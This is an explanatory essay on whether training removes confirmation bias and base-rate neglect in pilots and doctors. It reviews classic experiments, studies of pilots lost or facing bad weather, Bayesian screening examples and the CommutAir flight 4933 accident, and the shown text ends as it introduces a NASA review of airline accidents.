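# Cognitive biases in trained experts: the evidence from aviation and medicine

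## What are confirmation bias and base-rate neglect, and how could training remove them?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability or logic. Psychologists have documented such biases for more than half a century, often by giving students unfamiliar puzzles. Pilots and doctors train for years, handle thousands of real cases, and can kill people by making mistakes. If practice or teaching removes a bias in anyone, it should do so in them. If they make the same errors as students, their training has either not addressed the bias or not removed its cause.

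Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, cite one list of 53 biases and another of 42 in social judgment alone. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, report that researchers have named more than a hundred in medicine. Two of these biases, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect, have a long experimental history and bear directly on the work of experts. Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence so that it favours what one already believes. Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common a condition is when judging whether an individual has it.

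### Bias, ignorance and random error

Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain test result have a disease, and three groups of doctors estimate this figure. The first group has never learned how common the disease is, so they guess. Their errors come from ignorance, which can be corrected by telling them how common it is. The second group's answers range from 2% to 18% but average close to 10%. These errors are random, and pooling the estimates reduces them. The third group knows every relevant figure but still answers around 70%. This is bias, because the errors lean in one direction and adding more estimates of the same kind will not cancel them. Amoretti and Lalumera attribute most diagnostic errors of this sort to doctors misapplying knowledge they already have. One can seldom tell from a single wrong answer which of these faults produced it.

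Whether a judgment counts as biased depends on the standard used to assess it, and psychologists disagree about standards. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that many studies of bias in social psychology state no clear standard, and that the accepted standards have changed. Around 1960, the model of good reasoning was the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientist should try to refute a hypothesis. Many researchers now prefer the rules of probability.

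Departing from the standard can also be good practice. Amoretti and Lalumera describe a physician who must decide whether to send a patient to the coronary care unit. The physician first looks for a particular change in the electrocardiogram that marks a heart attack, and admits the patient at once if it is there. This search for confirmation is quick and dependable, but it misleads when the signs are unreliable or the patient's illness takes an unusual form. So a researcher who wants to show a bias in experts has to state a standard and give some reason to think it suits the task.

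### Confirmation bias

In the standard review, *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people are mostly unaware that they are selecting evidence to fit a hypothesis. A barrister who deliberately gathers evidence for only one side is not biased in this sense. People also favour hypotheses that they have no reason to care about.

Confirmation bias can affect what evidence a person looks for (biased search), how they read ambiguous findings (biased interpretation), and how much weight they give to findings whose meaning is plain (biased weighting). Nickerson cites a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, an example of biased interpretation, in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off family rated her above her school grade, and those who believed that she came from a poor family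 rated her below it. Hahn and Harris recount a 1979 study of biased weighting, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each read one report that it deters crime and one that it does not. Both groups found the report that agreed with their own view more convincing, and they ended further apart, although mixed evidence should if anything have made them less sure.

The likelihood ratio is an exact measure of how much weight an observation deserves. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If 95% of patients with malaria have a fever, and so do 90% of the patients who might be mistaken for them, the ratio is barely above 1, and a fever barely helps distinguish malaria from the other illnesses. A doctor who thinks only "malaria causes fever, and here is a fever" has considered the first probability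 and ignored the second. Nickerson finds this omission in a number of experiments. Disconfirming evidence is an observation with a ratio far below 1, one that would be unlikely or impossible if the current belief were true.

Skipping evidence and explaining it away need different training. A checklist can make a pilot look at an instrument they would otherwise have skipped, but it does not help a pilot who looks and then explains the reading away.

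### Wason's 2-4-6 task and the reply to it

Most of this literature stems from an experiment on how people search for evidence. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set Wason told them whether it fit. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

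Most students thought of a narrower rule. One 19-year-old woman tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the numbers fit the rule, and announced that each number was two more than the last. Every triple that fits her rule also fits the true one, so testing more of them could never have shown her that she was wrong. Trying 3-4-20 would have refuted her rule, because it breaks that rule but still fits the true one.

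Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced nothing. The six had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The six also tried about 1.8 triples that clashed with a reason they had already given for every compatible one, while the 22 tried about 0.24.

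Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously when a problem does not look scientific. He did not use the phrase "confirmation bias", which Rowntree (2012), in *The Role of Experience in the Susceptibility to Confirmation Bias in Pilots*, traces to a 1977 paper by other psychologists. More hopefully, of the 13 students who announced a single wrong rule, ten gave the right one at their next attempt, so one clear correction was enough for them. Three others announced essentially the same rule again in different words, and Wason thought the new wording had persuaded them that they had changed the rule.

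Norman Wetherick, an early critic, objected that a triple alone does not show why a participant chose it. A student who writes 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "numbers rising by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason responded with further analyses and experiments. Nickerson reports that some participants in these experiments understood falsification and many did not.

Klayman and Ha (1987) gave a more damaging reply in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They described the students' habit as a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes". Whether this is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Positive tests are unable to refute a guess only when it lies wholly inside the true rule, as the usual guess does in Wason's task. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", the triple 1-3-5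 would have drawn a "no" and refuted "rising by two". If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted the guess.

They then asked which kind of test is likelier to expose a mistake when one does not know the truth in advance. Let *p* be the proportion of cases that have some property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out a set of about the same size. Every case wrongly included is then matched by a case wrongly left out. If *a* is the chance that an included case is wrong and *b* the chance that an excluded case is wrong, it follows that

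*p* × *a* = (1 − *p*) × *b*, and so *a* / *b* = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

When fewer than half of patients have a disease and an imperfect rule of thumb picks out as many patients as have it, checking the patients it picks out is more likely to reveal an error than checking the rest. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out ten patients, six of them correctly. Four of those ten are healthy, and four sick patients remain among the other 990. Re-examining a patient the rule picked out reveals an error four times in ten, while examining one of the others reveals an error about once in 250. Most diseases and aircraft faults are rare, so experts who look where they expect trouble are often testing their beliefs in the most efficient way.

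Klayman and Ha note that the argument assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule, and that all errors are equally serious. When a disease is dangerous and infectious, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so it matters more to check the patients who tested negative. People also use positive tests where they do not work, and one-sided feedback hides the failure. An employer, for example, sees how the people hired turn out but rarely learns about those rejected. In studies of pilots and doctors, then, an expert's preference for positive tests counts as a bias only if another test available at the time would have been more informative.

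### Base-rate neglect

Base-rate neglect is judged against a firmer standard, Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is taken into account (its posterior probability). The rule dates from the eighteenth century. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* dates its use by psychologists to judge human reasoning to some two hundred years later, and quotes Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's early verdict that man "is not Bayesian at all".

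The usual example is screening for breast cancer. In some region 1% of women have the disease (the base rate, or prevalence). If a woman has it, the mammogram is positive with probability 90% (the sensitivity). If she does not, it is positive all the same with probability 9% (the false-positive rate). A woman tests positive. Bayes' rule gives her probability of cancer as

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

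= (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so nine of the 98 positive results are correct. The likelihood ratio also leads to this answer, because a positive result is ten times as probable with cancer as without it (90% against 9%) and so raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 10:99. A positive result is strong evidence, but cancer is still unlikely because it was so unlikely before the test.

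A person who ignores the base rate may answer 90%, mistaking the probability of a positive result given cancer for the probability of cancer given a positive result. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the sensitivity gives 81%. Applying Bayes' rule correctly but assuming that cancer and no cancer are equally likely beforehand gives 91%. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, gave this problem to 160 gynaecologists, and 60% of them answered between 80% and 90%. Another 19% answered 1%, which is the base rate, ignoring the test result. Doctors made the same mistakes on a bowel-cancer screening problem reported in *Simple tools for understanding risks*. The right answer was about 5%, but about half of them gave either the sensitivity (50%) or the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (47%).

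"Neglect" is too strong a word for much of this. Hahn and Harris note that people usually give the base rate some weight, but not enough, and that the direction of the resulting error depends on the numbers. If 99% of the women in a group had cancer, a positive mammogram would put the probability at 99.9%, and an answer of 90% would be too low. An experiment that uses only rare diseases will make it look as if people generally overestimate the probability of disease.

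It is also unclear how much of the error is bias and how much is ignorance of a method. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 final-year medical students an hour's training, half of it practice in turning percentages into counts of people. Before and after the training, the students attempted a problem in which a fifth of mushrooms are red, and a red one is poisonous with probability 20% and any other with probability 5%. They had to find the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red, which is 50%. The share of right answers rose from 36% to 64%, so many students had failed at first because nobody had shown them the technique. More than a third still failed after the training. The second test followed immediately, so we don't know how long the gain lasts.

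### The other biases

Several other biases recur in studies of pilots and doctors. Anchoring is staying too close to the first value or diagnosis received, such as one in a referral letter. Availability bias is judging something more likely because examples come easily to mind, as when a doctor who saw a rare infection last week suspects it again today. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Plan continuation bias is keeping to a plan, such as an approach to a runway, after conditions have changed enough to require a different one. Automation bias is relying on what an automated aid indicates, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking other information. Medical writers add premature closure, which is ending the search for a diagnosis before verifying the current one. These labels overlap, and several could apply to a crew that flew on into bad weather.

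### What it would mean for a bias to persist

Debiasing is any teaching, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a bias. Training could do this through instruction, which teaches a rule such as Bayes' theorem, or through practice, which gives trainees cases and, where possible, feedback on their outcomes. Some procedures instead help people catch their errors. For example, a pilot who must read out an altitude may be as prone to error as before but still catch the mistake.

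Practice brings experience, meaning time or cases in a job, but not necessarily expertise, meaning measured superior performance at it. Many studies record only experience. Rowntree sorted pilots by flight hours, and the "experienced" group ranged from 220 hours to 15,000. Such a study can show what happens to a bias as hours accumulate, but it provides little evidence about the best pilots.

The statement that a bias "persists" in experts can mean several things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to another.

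To show that experts still have a bias, a researcher needs working professionals, a task from their field and a defensible right answer, but not a group of novices. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, surveyed surgeons, 69% of whom had been in practice for more than 15 years. In a scenario about a suspected wrist fracture, only 11% correctly weighed a low prior probability against a positive scan. That is good evidence of base-rate neglect among experienced surgeons on that problem. Without a group of beginners, though, the survey cannot show whether the same surgeons would have done worse twenty years earlier.

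A stronger claim is that confirmation bias does not shrink with experience. Testing this requires comparing people at different stages of a career on the same task or, better, following the same people over time, since those who leave a profession may differ from those who stay. The groups also need to be large enough to detect a real difference. Rowntree compared 23 people who had never flown with 13 novice and 17 experienced pilots and found no relation between experience and confirmation bias. A study with groups that small could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience, so the finding is weaker than its wording suggests.

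Finally, the bias may disappear in the expert's own field and return outside it. To show this, a researcher would give experts and novices two problems with the same logical structure, one from the field and one from elsewhere, and find that the experts do better only on the first. The mushroom problem tests half of this, because the students had practised only on medical tests, and they did apply some of the method to the new problem.

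Amoretti and Lalumera report that writers on the subject typically describe cognitive biases as universal, affecting people regardless of expertise. This could mean that experts are also biased, or that they are as biased as novices. A radiologist who was half as biased as a student would fit the first claim but not the second. Comparing experts with novices is the way to test these empirical claims.

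How much training can reduce a bias may depend on where the bias comes from. On one account, it comes from language and argument. People take a position, put it into words and then look for reasons to defend it, as Wason's students did when they reworded a refuted rule. On the other, it comes from perception, learning from reward and the accumulation of evidence, which are low-level processes that work without words. If the first account is right, animals and people doing wordless tasks should show little of the bias, and teaching people to argue or calculate differently should help a good deal. If the second is right, the bias should appear even without language, and experts could be able to state the correct rule and still see what they expect to see.

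## Do pilots look for evidence that they are wrong?

Getting lost is a natural place to look for confirmation bias in aviation, because lost pilots have to guess where they are and then check the guess. Pilots of light aircraft learn a fixed drill for this. They circle at a safe height, estimate their position from the flight plan, the time, their speed and the last place they were sure of, and mark it on the map with a "circle of uncertainty". Then they test this estimate by picking out distinctive features on the ground and trying to find them inside the circle on the map.

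Andrew Gilbey and Stephen Hill, of Massey University in New Zealand, turned this drill into a reasoning task in which the circle is in the wrong place. Other psychologists have since adapted the task but kept this feature.

### The lost-pilot task

In one of the four scenarios Rowntree wrote, the participant imagines flying a light aircraft from Napier to Auckland, detouring around thunderclouds and no longer being sure of the aircraft's position. An aviation chart shows the circle. The pilot can see a town directly below, a road and a railway running side by side, and large pine forests to the east, west and north. The participant has to choose which of these is most useful for deciding whether the aircraft is inside the circle.

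The town, the road and the railway fit the circle, and they also fit the aircraft's true position elsewhere on the chart. The forests fit only the true position. Suppose that the pilot is 70% sure of being in the circle, and that the true position is the only alternative. The pilot would see a town at either place, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.70 × 1) / (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 1) = 70%,

and the sight of the town changes nothing. The same holds for the road and railway. At the circle, however, the pilot would have no chance of seeing the forests, so

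(0.70 × 0) / (0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 1) = 0.

The forests show that the guess is wrong, and no number of towns could do that.

The forests lower the 70% to zero only if the chart is right. One of Rowntree's participants distrusted forests because felling changes them. If a pilot in the circle had a one-in-ten chance of seeing a forest missing from the chart, the forests would lower the 70% to about 19%, which still makes them far more informative than the town. Seeing the town leaves the 70% unchanged only if the alternative position also has a town. If the pilot might instead be anywhere on the chart, and perhaps half the possible places have a town, seeing one could reasonably raise the 70% to 82%, so choosing the town is an understandable mistake.

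Because all three features are already in view, the task tests whether people recognise the most informative observation, not whether they would have looked for it. It is therefore closer to a test of biased weighting than of biased search.

### Trainees, orienteers and cadets

Gilbey and Hill (2012), in *Confirmation Bias in General Aviation Lost Procedures*, gave three such problems to pilots, psychology students and orienteers, who race on foot between checkpoints with a map and compass. The participants imagined being lost on a motorcycle, on a yacht or in an aircraft. Someone choosing at random would pick the disconfirming feature a third of the time. The pilots were trainees, some with 160 hours of flying, and they chose a confirming feature over 82% of the time, according to Jarrett (2012), in *If your plane gets lost you'd better hope there's an orienteer*. The students did no better,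 even just after a lecture on confirmation bias. Only the 21 orienteers beat chance, choosing the disconfirming feature 67% of the time.

The orienteers' success suggests that the wording of the problems was not hopelessly confusing. Practice may explain why they did so well. Orienteers compare the map with the ground all the time and soon lose a race if they misread a feature, whereas a student pilot may seldom be lost. But people who already look for evidence that they are wrong may also be more likely to take up the sport, and there were only 21 orienteers.

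Rowntree's scores show no sign that flying hours teach people to look for evidence that they are wrong, even if map reading under pressure does. The correlation between scores and flying hours was −0.10. The 53 participants averaged 1.1 disconfirming choices out of four, where guessing would give 1.3. The non-pilots averaged 1.2, and the novice and experienced pilots both averaged 1.0.

These averages are poor evidence of a bias, since no group did significantly worse than guessing. In three of the four scenarios combined, participants chose the disconfirming feature 55 times out of 159, or 35%, almost exactly the rate for guessing. In the fourth, where engine trouble has distracted a pilot on the way to Dunedin, only three of the 53 people chose the disconfirming feature, a pine forest to the east, while 40 chose the road and railway directly below. The whole shortfall comes from this scenario,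 so its particular map and landmarks may explain it as much as any general habit of mind does.

Rowntree also asked people to explain their choices. For 44 of the 212 choices, they said they were looking for something that contradicted the circle, and 37 of these choices were correct. The other 21 correct choices were made for different reasons. One participant, for example, picked a swamp because swamps are less common than towns and mountains. Non-pilots and novices most often looked for a match with the circle, while the experienced pilots favoured roads, railways, towns and large landmarks. Nobody else checked how Rowntree categorised the comments, but if the categories are right, experience changed the reasons people gave without improving their answers.

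Pilots are sensibly trained to prefer big landmarks. One participant explained that the procedure for lost pilots starts with "the big picture" and works inwards. A railway is easy to see and hard to mistake for anything else, but it does not help a pilot tell two places apart when both have one.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Style and Flight Experience Influence on Confirmation Bias in Lost Procedures*, found a clearer bias. They translated Gilbey and Hill's problems into Chinese and gave them to 34 male undergraduates and 28 male air force cadets. Participants chose the disconfirming feature 19% of the time, well below the one-third expected from guessing, and half never chose it. Overall, the cadets did not do significantly better than the undergraduates.

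Xu and colleagues also selected participants by thinking style. Their test timed people as they judged statements about categories ("bookcases and chairs belong to one category") and about appearance ("bananas are the same color as tomatoes"). It classed people who were relatively quick with categories as verbal thinkers and people who were relatively quick with appearance as visual thinkers. The visual thinkers averaged 0.78 disconfirming choices out of three, compared with 0.37 for the verbal thinkers. This difference is relevant to whether such biases come from language. Flying experience made a difference only among the verbal thinkers, where the cadets averaged 0.69 and the undergraduates 0.12.

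That interaction is easy to overrate. The averages amount to nine disconfirming choices out of 39 by the verbal cadets and two out of 51 by the verbal undergraduates, so a few different answers would have removed it. Nine out of 39 is also below the rate expected from guessing. The "experienced" group were cadets aged about 20 with at least 50 hours of flying, and cadets differ from other students in more than flying time.

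Xu and colleagues then asked 26 other cadets how they had made their choices. Eleven had looked for features that matched the circle, and they averaged 0.09 disconfirming choices out of three. Nine had gone by things such as the landmark's size or nearness, and averaged 0.56. Six had ruled out features that appeared in several places on the map, and averaged 1.83. These six seem to have had a useful rule that they could follow without trying to prove themselves wrong. They only had to notice that a feature found in several places could not pinpoint their location.

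The scoring does not always reward this reasoning. One cadet chose the airport, explaining that the map had several wide river mouths but only one airport. Xu and colleagues class aircraft landing behind the town as a confirming feature, so the cadet, who had considered which observation was more distinctive, received the same mark as someone who had simply looked for a match.

### Forecasts and what pilots see

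Bad weather poses a more common version of the same problem. A pilot flying by visual rules must stay clear of cloud, keep the ground in sight, and decide during the flight whether that will remain possible. For his doctoral thesis, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), Walmsley ran online experiments on anchoring, confirmation bias and outcome bias in pilots' judgment. He and Gilbey published the experiments as *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2016).

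For the anchoring experiment, Walmsley showed 201 pilots simulated cockpit views, all with a cloud base of 2,500 feet and visibility of 16 km. Before each view the pilots read a forecast that was either better than this, such as cloud at 3,800 feet and visibility of 25 km, or worse by the same margin, such as 1,200 feet and 7 km. On average, they estimated the cloud base at 2,468 feet and visibility at 15.5 km after good forecasts, and at 1,756 feet and 11.5 km after poor ones. They also thought it slightly safer to continue after a good forecast, rating it 6.6 on a nine-point scale against 6.2 after a poor one. Forecasts shifted the cloud estimates of pilots with more than 1,000 hours about as much as those of less experienced pilots, and shifted the more experienced pilots' visibility estimates more.

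Jose Perezgonzalez, who had co-supervised the thesis, rejected the conclusion that the pilots' judgment was biased. In *Sorry to say, but pilots' decisions were not irrational* (2016), he compared their answers with the weather in the pictures instead of with each other. By that standard, pilots who had read a good forecast were nearly right about both cloud and visibility. Only the poor forecasts misled pilots, who then erred towards caution. He also pointed out that Walmsley had no control group of pilots who judged the pictures without a forecast.

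The missing control group weakens both sides. If pilots with no forecast would have put the cloud base at 2,100 feet, then the good forecasts also shifted pilots' estimates, which were accurate only because those forecasts happened to push them in the right direction. Pilots judged the same picture differently depending on what they had read, and comparing their answers with the true weather does not remove that effect.

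A stronger objection is that a forecast is evidence, and a pilot should give it some weight. The good and poor forecasts differed by 2,600 feet on average and the resulting estimates by about 700 feet, so pilots in effect gave the forecast about a quarter of the weight. Perezgonzalez notes that even a five-kilometre difference is hard to judge by eye when visibility is 16 km. Anyone using Bayes' rule to combine a vague impression with a reliable forecast would also reach an estimate between the two. A quarter is too much only if the forecast was old or unreliable, and Walmsley told the pilots only that they had received it before the flight. The experiment therefore shows that forecasts influence what pilots report seeing, but not that the influence is too strong.

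The dispute also concerned how many pilots were biased. In The Independent's *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions*, Gilbey said that all but a small minority were. Perezgonzalez replied in his *Open letter to The Independent* (2016) that half of the pilots had shown no anchoring, and that continuing was a rational choice for all of them because the weather was well within the legal limits. His figure of one half assumes that separate groups of pilots read the good and poor forecasts, but Walmsley gave each pilot a mixture. Gilbey's claim does not follow from averages either, because an average can shift when some people change their answers a lot and others do not change them at all. Perezgonzalez's point about the legal limits is sound, and nobody in this experiment chose to fly into dangerous weather.

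### Reasons to continue and reasons to turn back

The experiment on confirmation bias more closely resembled a dangerous decision. Walmsley showed 278 pilots photographs taken from the air in marginal weather and asked them to imagine heading for a nearby aerodrome in each of five scenes. In one, a passenger is airsick and the nearest suitable alternative is an hour away. The pilots had to choose which statement was most useful in deciding whether they could safely continue: that they can see through the rain shower ahead, that another aircraft flew the same way safely ten minutes earlier, or that they will almost certainly have to fly through cloud.

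The statement about cloud is the disconfirming one, because a pilot who has to enter cloud cannot make the flight visually. A pilot with a clear view through the rain could still find the cloud too low to fly under, and the other aircraft may have been lucky.

On average, the pilots made 1.78 disconfirming choices out of five. Guessing would give 1.67, because two of every three statements were confirming. In his thesis, Walmsley calls this an overwhelming preference for confirming evidence, which is too strong for a result so close to chance. The published paper reports only that there was no evidence that pilots favoured disconfirming statements.

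Even so, the pilots were not guessing. Guessing would have led about 37 of the 278 to make no disconfirming choices and about 13 to make four or five, but 69 made none and 45 made four or five. The average therefore combines a group who kept choosing reasons to continue with a smaller group who kept choosing reasons to turn back. On this evidence, it is more useful to ask which pilots have a confirmation bias than whether pilots in general do.

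Experience does not seem to make pilots more likely to look for disconfirming evidence. Pilots with more than 1,000 hours averaged 1.48 disconfirming choices and the rest averaged 1.86, a small difference that was barely significant. The 21 student pilots did best, averaging 2.76. The 46 holders of an airline transport licence averaged only 1.46, although they had flown 7,625 hours on average and were among the most experienced pilots in any of these experiments.

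Walmsley suggests that the students may have been uncomfortable with such weather and so looked for reasons not to fly. In that case they were also seeking confirmation, but of a different belief. Pilots who had at some time flown into cloud under visual rules made fewer disconfirming choices than those who had not (1.46 against 1.96). Seeking confirmation may have led them into the cloud, but those pilots were also older and more likely to have had instrument training, which could make cloud seem less alarming.

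Perezgonzalez criticised the wording of the statements. Many of the confirming ones stated facts, for example that the cloud base remains above the aircraft's current level. The disconfirming statement in the same scene was that a dark cloud "may produce a heavy rain shower at any time". A pilot who prefers a fact to a possibility is not obviously biased. This objection is strongest against the two scenes whose disconfirming statement depends on the word "may", and weaker against another in which the cloud base is "too close to the ground". But even there the right answer is less clear than on the chart, where the forests rule out the circle. All five stories also gave the pilot a reason to land quickly.

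### Judging decisions by their results

Pilots also learn from accounts of other people's flights, but they can learn the wrong lesson if outcome bias makes a reckless decision look sound because the flight ended safely. In Walmsley's remaining experiment, 300 pilots with an average of 3,595 hours rated the decisions of hypothetical pilots who had flown into worsening weather. They rated the decisions more favourably when the flight had ended well than when it had ended badly, although the hypothetical pilots had relied on the same information.

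According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Walmsley and Gilbey worried that pilots who take a risk and get lucky will come to see their decision as wise. The control group's ratings give this worry little support, because reading about a safe landing did not make the decision look better than having no news of the outcome. Perezgonzalez points out that both groups gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Only the pilots who had read about a crash called the decision somewhat poor and somewhat risky.

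Judging by results is not always a mistake. A reader of a short account does not know everything the pilot could see, so a crash is some evidence that conditions were worse than the account described. Outcome bias means giving this evidence too much weight, which is harder to demonstrate than a difference between two groups of ratings.

A later experiment avoids part of this difficulty. *Understanding the past* (Walmsley and Gilbey, 2019) compared how pilots judged safe flights, crashes and close calls. According to *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019), the researchers had 142 pilots read about pilots without instrument training who had taken off into doubtful weather. In the close calls, the pilot accidentally flew into cloud but turned around and got out. Participants judged these decisions much as they judged flights on which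 nothing went wrong. This is more worrying than their harsh judgments of crashes, because entering cloud shows that the margin was thin, and the participants knew the pilot had done so but seem to have given it hardly any weight.

The same study found no evidence of availability bias. Reading about a crash or a safe flight had no detectable effect on the pilots' later decisions, although the sample was large enough to reveal one. Another 62 pilots estimated how likely each of three planned flights was to end safely, with the pilot turning back, or in a crash. Ten days later, the researchers told them how each flight had ended and asked them to recall their estimates. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots remembered giving that result a higher probability than they had. This is hindsight bias, and pilots who believe they predicted a crash have less reason to think they could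 have one themselves. Walmsley cautioned that most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

Pilots with an instrument rating, who have trained to fly in cloud, gave similar results. Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 of them to rate decisions in four scenarios. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, describes two of them. In one, a crew continues an approach despite heavy rain on the radar and either lands safely or meets a downdraught and has to climb away. In the other, a crew lands in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions and either stops safely or runs off the end of the runway. When the flight ended well, participants rated the decision as better and less risky, and thought they would have been more likely to make it themselves.

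The researchers split the pilots at 2,000 hours in command and found a similar effect in both groups. The cut-off in the study of Chinese cadets was only 50 hours, so this result is better evidence about professionals. A sample of only 60 pilots, though, could have been too small to detect a moderate reduction in the effect among the more experienced group.

### How experienced pilots search for information

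Many of the pilots in these studies were still learning to fly or had only recently learned. Gilbey and Hill tested trainees, and Xu and colleagues tested cadets. Participants did the tasks on paper or on a screen, not while flying, and Rowntree's could answer at home. Pilots might be worse at looking for evidence against their beliefs in real flight, because a busy pilot has less attention to spare for it. They might also be better at it, because they can fly on for a minute and look again, while participants had to choose from three features and stop.

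The choice of evidence matters particularly for testing expertise, because an expert may be good at knowing what to look for. In *Expertise in Aeronautical Weather-Related Decision Making*, Wiggins and O'Hare (1995) gave inexperienced, intermediate and experienced pilots six computer-simulated flights and recorded which information they looked up and how they described their thinking. The groups differed in the amount and kind of searching they did. Summing up this work and a 2003 follow-up, Walmsley reports that experienced pilots generally decided more efficiently, using fewer but more specific cues.

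Flying hours therefore change how pilots gather evidence, even though they made little difference to the choice between a town and a forest. But a more selective search is not necessarily less biased. A pilot who knows that cloud height will decide the matter is right to check only that. If the pilot has misjudged the situation, though, checking fewer cues leaves fewer chances to discover the mistake.

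## What do airline accidents and simulators show about experienced crews?

Unlike many of the pilots in these experiments, airline pilots train in simulators throughout their careers and fly in pairs, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Accident investigations and simulated flights show how they handle information that contradicts what they expect.

### CommutAir flight 4933

On 4 March 2019, a CommutAir regional jet with 31 people on board flew from Newark to Presque Isle, Maine, and landed on snow-covered grass beside the runway. The first officer and two passengers had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2022) that confirmation bias led the crew to keep descending.

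In poor visibility, pilots line up with a runway by following a radio beam called the localizer. A needle in the cockpit stays centred while the aircraft is on the beam. At Presque Isle, two to five feet of snow lay near the antenna, and a test flight three days after the accident found the beam about 200 feet too far to the right. The runway is 150 feet wide, so a crew who kept the needle centred would miss the runway.

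The first officer flew the aircraft while the captain monitored the approach and looked for the runway. Company rules required them to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around) if they could not see the runway or its lights and markings by 200 feet above the ground, or if they doubted the landing would succeed. On the first approach, the captain called the runway in sight, and the first officer replied that he saw something that looked like one. Then the captain saw a tower very close to the aircraft and ordered a go-around. The tower was most likely a 30-foot pole with a wind sensor, about 325 feet to the right of the runway's centreline.

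An aircraft on the correct path would not have passed so close to the pole, so seeing it was disconfirming evidence. The pilots explained it differently. The captain thought the aircraft had drifted when the first officer looked up from his instruments, and she told him to stay on them longer next time. Her instruction made the crew depend even more on the misplaced beam. They also agreed to divert to Vermont if they could not see the runway.

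On the second approach, the captain again called the runway in sight just after the aircraft reached 200 feet. The first officer said he could not see it yet and would keep following his instruments, and the captain told him several times to "stay in". About 14 seconds after her call, both pilots expressed confusion about what they were seeing. Three seconds later the aircraft touched down. The captain had seen the tower again, but she told investigators that the aircraft had levelled off to clear it before continuing to descend.

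The needles would be centred whether or not the beam was in the right place, so centred needles were not evidence that it was. They were like the town in the lost-pilot task, while the pole was like the forests.

At first, the crew could still reasonably have doubted that the beam was wrong. Suppose that one localizer in 10,000 is this far out of line, and that a crew is 1,000 times as likely to see the pole so close if the beam is wrong as if it is right. Seeing the pole would then raise the probability of a faulty beam to only about 9%, and drifting off course might well be the better explanation. But the first officer had flown to Presque Isle five days earlier and noticed that the beam disagreed with the aircraft's navigation computer, which he mentioned to the captain before departure. If his warning raised the initial probability to one in 100, seeing the pole would raise it to about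 91%. The NTSB found that neither pilot considered a faulty beam. The rule required them to go around if they doubted the landing, even if they were not sure the beam was faulty.

The finding of confirmation bias fits the captain better than the first officer. She treated the tower as a reason to climb away on one approach and explained it away on the next, which is biased interpretation. The first officer may simply have trusted her. He was looking at his instruments because she had told him to, and by the time he looked out, he had too little time to work out where the aircraft was.

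There were other possible causes. The first officer had been ill with flu and had slept for at most five hours. He also had sleep apnoea and had hardly used his breathing machine that week. The NTSB listed his fatigue as a contributing factor because it judged that fatigue had worsened his confirmation bias. No one can measure that effect after the event, and fatigue may also make a pilot miss things without any confirmation bias.

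The captain's training record suggests another explanation. She had 5,655 flying hours, but she failed her first test for the Embraer in 2017, and CommutAir had twice placed her under increased scrutiny for training failures. The NTSB's analysis describes her foundation for being a captain as inadequate, although its statement of probable cause does not include this. She was experienced, but her record shows little sign of expertise, so the accident is poor evidence about what the best pilots do.

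At least six pilots had encountered the problem with the beam in the five days before the accident, and none had filed a company safety report. One crew told air traffic control about it on the night of 2 March. The manager who received this report was waiting for a second aircraft to confirm it. He or she was on the ground and had a day and a half to think, but mistook the lack of a second report for a sign that the problem had gone away. No other instrument flight arrived until flight 4933, so there would have been no second report whether or not the beam was faulty. The lack of one therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was not evidence either way.

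### Would another crew have done the same?

In *The Limits of Expertise* (2006), Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed the 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that the NTSB had attributed mainly to crew error. They wanted to find out whether only weak crews make errors like these. For each accident, they asked why any airline crew in the same situation, knowing only what the accident crew knew at each moment, might be vulnerable to the same error. They accepted that nobody can know for certain why a particular crew erred.

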